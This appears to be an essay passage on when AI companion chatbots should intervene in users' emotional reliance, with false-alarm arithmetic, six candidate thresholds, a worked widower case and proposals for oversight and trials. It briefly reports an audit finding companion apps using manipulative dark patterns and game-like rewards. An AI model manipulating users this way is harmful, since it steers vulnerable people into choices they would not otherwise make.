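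Software can hardly settle questions on which experts disagree. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 50 clinicians sorted written cases into four levels of urgency, and pairs of clinicians who judged the same case agreed 63% of the time. Clinicians agree somewhat more on how a chatbot should reply. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 71% to 77% agreement on whether replies were desirable. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six clinicians rated how chatbots handled suicide risk, and their ratings had a reliability of 0.77, where 1 is perfect.

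But writing a good reply is different from judging the user correctly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a test for emotional reliance that also checks what the model writes. None of these studies measured how often clinicians agree that a particular person is emotionally reliant, which a company would need to know before restricting anyone.

### Counting the false alarms

Suppose a chatbot has 800 million weekly users and 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million, show emotional reliance, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. A hypothetical detector catches 90% of the reliant users. The table shows what happens if it also wrongly flags 1% or 0.1% of everyone else.

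| Others wrongly flagged | True cases found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.08 million | 8 million | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1.08 million | 800,000 | 57% |

The less accurate detector correctly flags 1.08 million reliant users and wrongly flags 7.99 million other people. Intervening therefore does more good than harm only if the average benefit to a reliant user is more than about 7.4 times the average harm to someone wrongly flagged. With the more accurate detector, the benefit need only be more than 0.74 times the harm.

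A gentle message could pass this test. For example, the assistant might remark once that the widower has not mentioned his friends lately and ask how they are. If nothing is wrong, he loses a few seconds and may be slightly annoyed, which we can count as 1 unit of harm. The message would be worth sending if it did reliant users 8 units of good on average, which is a modest requirement.

Locking him out for a week might do him 100 units of harm, since he would lose his evenings with the companion and wonder what he had done wrong. For the policy to do more good than harm, the lockout would have to benefit the average reliant user by more than 740 units, or 74 with the better detector. Nobody has shown that it would benefit them at all. Reliant users may also suffer most from losing a companion, and if the lockout harms them on balance, even a perfect detector could not justify it.

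Small burdens on users add up when the company runs the detector every week. If the detector wrongly flagged a random 1% of users each week, about 41% would receive at least one false alarm in a year. In practice, it would repeatedly flag the same people, because it would keep reacting to the same grief and habits. A company that sends the widower a message should therefore remember his answer.

The company could reduce false alarms by checking only people who use the chatbot for companionship. If there were 32 million of them, including all the reliant users, wrongly flagging 1% of the non-reliant ones would produce about 308,000 false alarms, and 78% of flags would be correct. The error rate would probably rise, though, because contented companionship users resemble reliant users much more than people asking for recipes do.

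The calculation lets one person's gain make up for another's loss, which is a mistake if autonomy is a right. A hospital may not detain a healthy man just because its detention policy helps patients on average, and a company cannot justify locking out the widower by pointing to benefits for strangers. The calculation also counts every reliant user as someone who needs help, although some understand their situation and have chosen it.

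A person who believes in such a right can still weigh overall benefits against harms for measures that do not infringe it. The widower can ignore a message, so messages can reasonably be judged by whether they do more good than harm overall. Before locking him out, the company would need evidence that his own choice was not voluntary enough, even if lockouts did more good than harm overall. Arneson would allow a large enough benefit to override the right, but he too would need evidence of the benefit. Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar practical rule through different reasoning. They argue that more intrusive interventions should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a high-stakes one.

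### Six candidate lines

**Manipulation by the product.** A major advantage of this line is that an inspector can test the product without anyone having to diagnose the user. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of five popular companion apps, found substantial use of game-like rewards and dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. But an assistant that never pleads or flatters can still do harm, for example if a lonely man talks to no one else all year.

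**Acute danger.** When someone may soon die or has lost touch with reality, the choice may not be voluntary and nobody can undo the result. The intervention can also be narrow, as with the trusted contact feature that OpenAI was considering in 2025 and has since introduced. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, the person the user names must accept within a week. If automated monitoring later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff review the case before it does. The notification includes no transcript, and OpenAI aims to complete reviews in under an hour, according to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*. A terminally ill woman who calmly discusses an assisted death that is legal where she lives is a difficult case, because she expects to die soon but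 there may be nothing wrong with her choice.

**Impaired functioning** is an attractive place to draw the line because it concerns how a person's life is going, not whether their tastes are unusual. *Frictionless Love* (2026) applies six signs of behavioural addiction to AI companions. Two would suit a rule, namely that the conversations harm the person's relationships or work and that attempts to quit fail. Other signs, such as using the AI for comfort, would apply to almost everyone who confides in it. But impairment can have another cause. A depressed man may be neglecting his job while his AI companion is the one thing that gets him out of bed.

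A threshold based on hours of use is simple, treats everyone alike and doesn't require the company to read users' conversations, but it may measure the wrong thing. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 adults about their motives for using AI and, a year later, about use that they found hard to control and that interfered with their lives. Stronger motives predicted more problems, and using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for much more of this link than frequency of use did (0.32 against 0.10).

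That comparison has weaknesses. Suh and colleagues measured purpose, frequency and problems in the same survey, and the scale they adapted counts turning to AI to relieve anxiety as a problem, so part of the link may come from how they measured it. Only seven participants scored above the midpoint of the scale. Still, Suh and colleagues are right to warn against treating heavy use as a disorder when it does not impair anyone's life. A housebound woman might talk to an AI companion for five hours a day because illness has left her with few other pleasures.

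**Romantic or sexual content.** People usually expect a romance to be exclusive, so an AI partner seems more likely than an AI friend to displace a person. Companies can also recognise such content fairly easily. But a married couple might write erotic stories together with a chatbot, and people can be harmed without any romance. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) distinguishes escapist role-play and simulated companionship from "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people pursue ideas or information. Allan Brooks's account of his mathematical delusion seems closest to the last, and a ban on flirting would not have helped him.

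The assistant could restrict itself only when the user has asked it to in advance, so that the company does not have to decide what is good for the user. Suppose a widower asks the assistant on Monday to refuse personal conversation after eleven at night, and on Thursday his brother dies at midnight. The assistant should make an exception in an emergency, but if he can invoke that exception whenever he likes, the limit is useless. The people who most need a limit may also never ask for one.

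### Four versions of the widower

The table covers four versions of the widower's case: he is content and socially active, he is withdrawing from his friends, he is showing signs of mania, or he is well but wants the assistant to stop reminding him to take breaks and see people. Each cell shows whether the line would give the company a reason to act.

| Line | Content and active | Withdrawing | Signs of mania | Wants reminders to stop |
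|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation by the product | No | Only if the assistant encourages it | Only if the assistant exploits it | No |
| Acute danger | No | No | Yes | No |
| Impaired functioning | No | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Thirty minutes of use | Yes | Yes | Only when the time is up | Yes |
| Romantic or sexual content | No | No | No | No |
| His own prior request | No | If he asked for a warning | If he named a contact | Yes, by stopping them |

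The thirty-minute rule applies to all four men in the same way. None of them falls under the rule on romance, since the widower has only ever called the assistant a friend.

Soft paternalists, hard paternalists and supporters of harm reduction would all leave the contented man alone for now, but for different reasons. A soft paternalist defers to his informed choice. A hard paternalist has no evidence that a limit would improve the man's life, but would reconsider if a good trial showed a large benefit. A supporter of harm reduction sees little harm to reduce, but would still want the assistant to let the man leave easily and to warn him before it changes.

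If he has stopped going to the bowls club and no longer rings his sister, all three would let the assistant raise the subject. Lee argues that heavy correction can provoke resistance and proposes adding a single cue to an otherwise supportive reply. For example, the assistant might say that his sister would probably enjoy the story he has just told. Lee has not tested the idea on users, but such a remark would be almost no burden to the man if he were well.

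The three views differ on what to do if he replies that he prefers his evenings as they are. The soft paternalist would check that he is not mistaken about something important or struggling to stop, and would then drop the subject. The hard paternalist could go on to impose a limit, but only with evidence that it would bring him back to his friends. The harm reductionist would offer to help him write to his sister, and would keep talking with him whether or not he did.

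In the third version, he has not slept for three nights and wants help giving away his house because his wife is sending him instructions. The three views nearly coincide here. The assistant should not help with the transfer or confirm the instructions. It should keep talking to him and urge him to get medical help. If he has named a contact for such an emergency, the company should alert that person.

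They would disagree once he had recovered. The soft paternalist would lift every restriction, while the hard paternalist might keep some in place to prevent a relapse. The harm reductionist would worry that a lasting ban would send him to a chatbot with no safeguards, and would rather help him plan for another episode while he is well.

The man who wants the reminders to stop looks like the easiest case. Soft paternalists would respect his request, and harm reductionists would add that nagging may drive him away. A hard paternalist might keep the reminders if they worked, because the intrusion is trivial, but nobody has shown that they work. Under New York's law, a covered AI companion would have to keep repeating its notice whether or not he wants it.

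The case is difficult because people in danger make the same request. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which users in acute suicidal crises angrily told Claude to stop suggesting crisis lines and refused all human help. So the assistant should stop routine reminders when he asks, but still respond to new signs of danger. Even then, it need not repeat a telephone number he has rejected. It could ask what makes the call so hard, or whether there is anyone he would be willing to text.

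### Who decides, and who can object?

A legislature is best placed to ban manipulation, because companies that profit from it are unlikely to stop on their own. Clinicians should help define acute danger and impaired functioning. But they are not trained to judge how much liberty a small gain in health is worth, and Nguyen and colleagues want the people affected by an intervention to have a say in its threshold. A panel for this purpose should include people who are happy with an AI companion and people who gave one up after it hurt them. The widower himself should decide about reminders and limits that concern only his own evenings.

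A company should not set the thresholds alone, since it may gain both from long conversations and from avoiding lawsuits. It also cannot simply follow its users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or taking over their decisions. People may enjoy being misled, or they may sometimes want to hand over a decision, and the ratings do not show which.

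Users also need a way to object. If the company only shows a message, a button that stops it from reappearing is enough. If the company restricts someone, it should tell them what it did and why, and let them appeal to a human reviewer. The restriction should lapse after a day or two unless the reviewer confirms it. An appeal can't undo an alert to a relative, so a person should review the case before the company sends one, as happens with ChatGPT's trusted contacts.

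Human review is practical only for rare interventions. The less accurate detector in the example would produce about 9 million flags a week. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 38,000 full-time reviewers, who would be reading strangers' private conversations. Nguyen and colleagues warn that safety monitoring can become surveillance, especially if companies keep user profiles or use those profiles to increase engagement. A company should therefore delete a mistaken flag, and it should not make the widower hand over two years of conversations to prove he is well.

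Any threshold set now will rest on limited evidence, so it should expire after a year or two unless someone can justify renewing it. The company could ask clinicians to interview a random sample of consenting users, some flagged and some not, to find out how often the detector is wrong. It should repeat the interviews after major updates, because people may talk differently to a new model. It could also send its message to a random half of flagged users and compare the two groups three months later. Crisis responses should be exempt from this trial.

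The company should announce beforehand which results would lead it to drop the message or strengthen it. If the message made no difference, even the small burden it places on users would be hard to justify. If a trial with volunteers found that a time limit led withdrawn people to see their friends again, hard paternalists would have some of the evidence they now lack. Soft paternalists would show that result to the widower and let him decide whether to set the limit.
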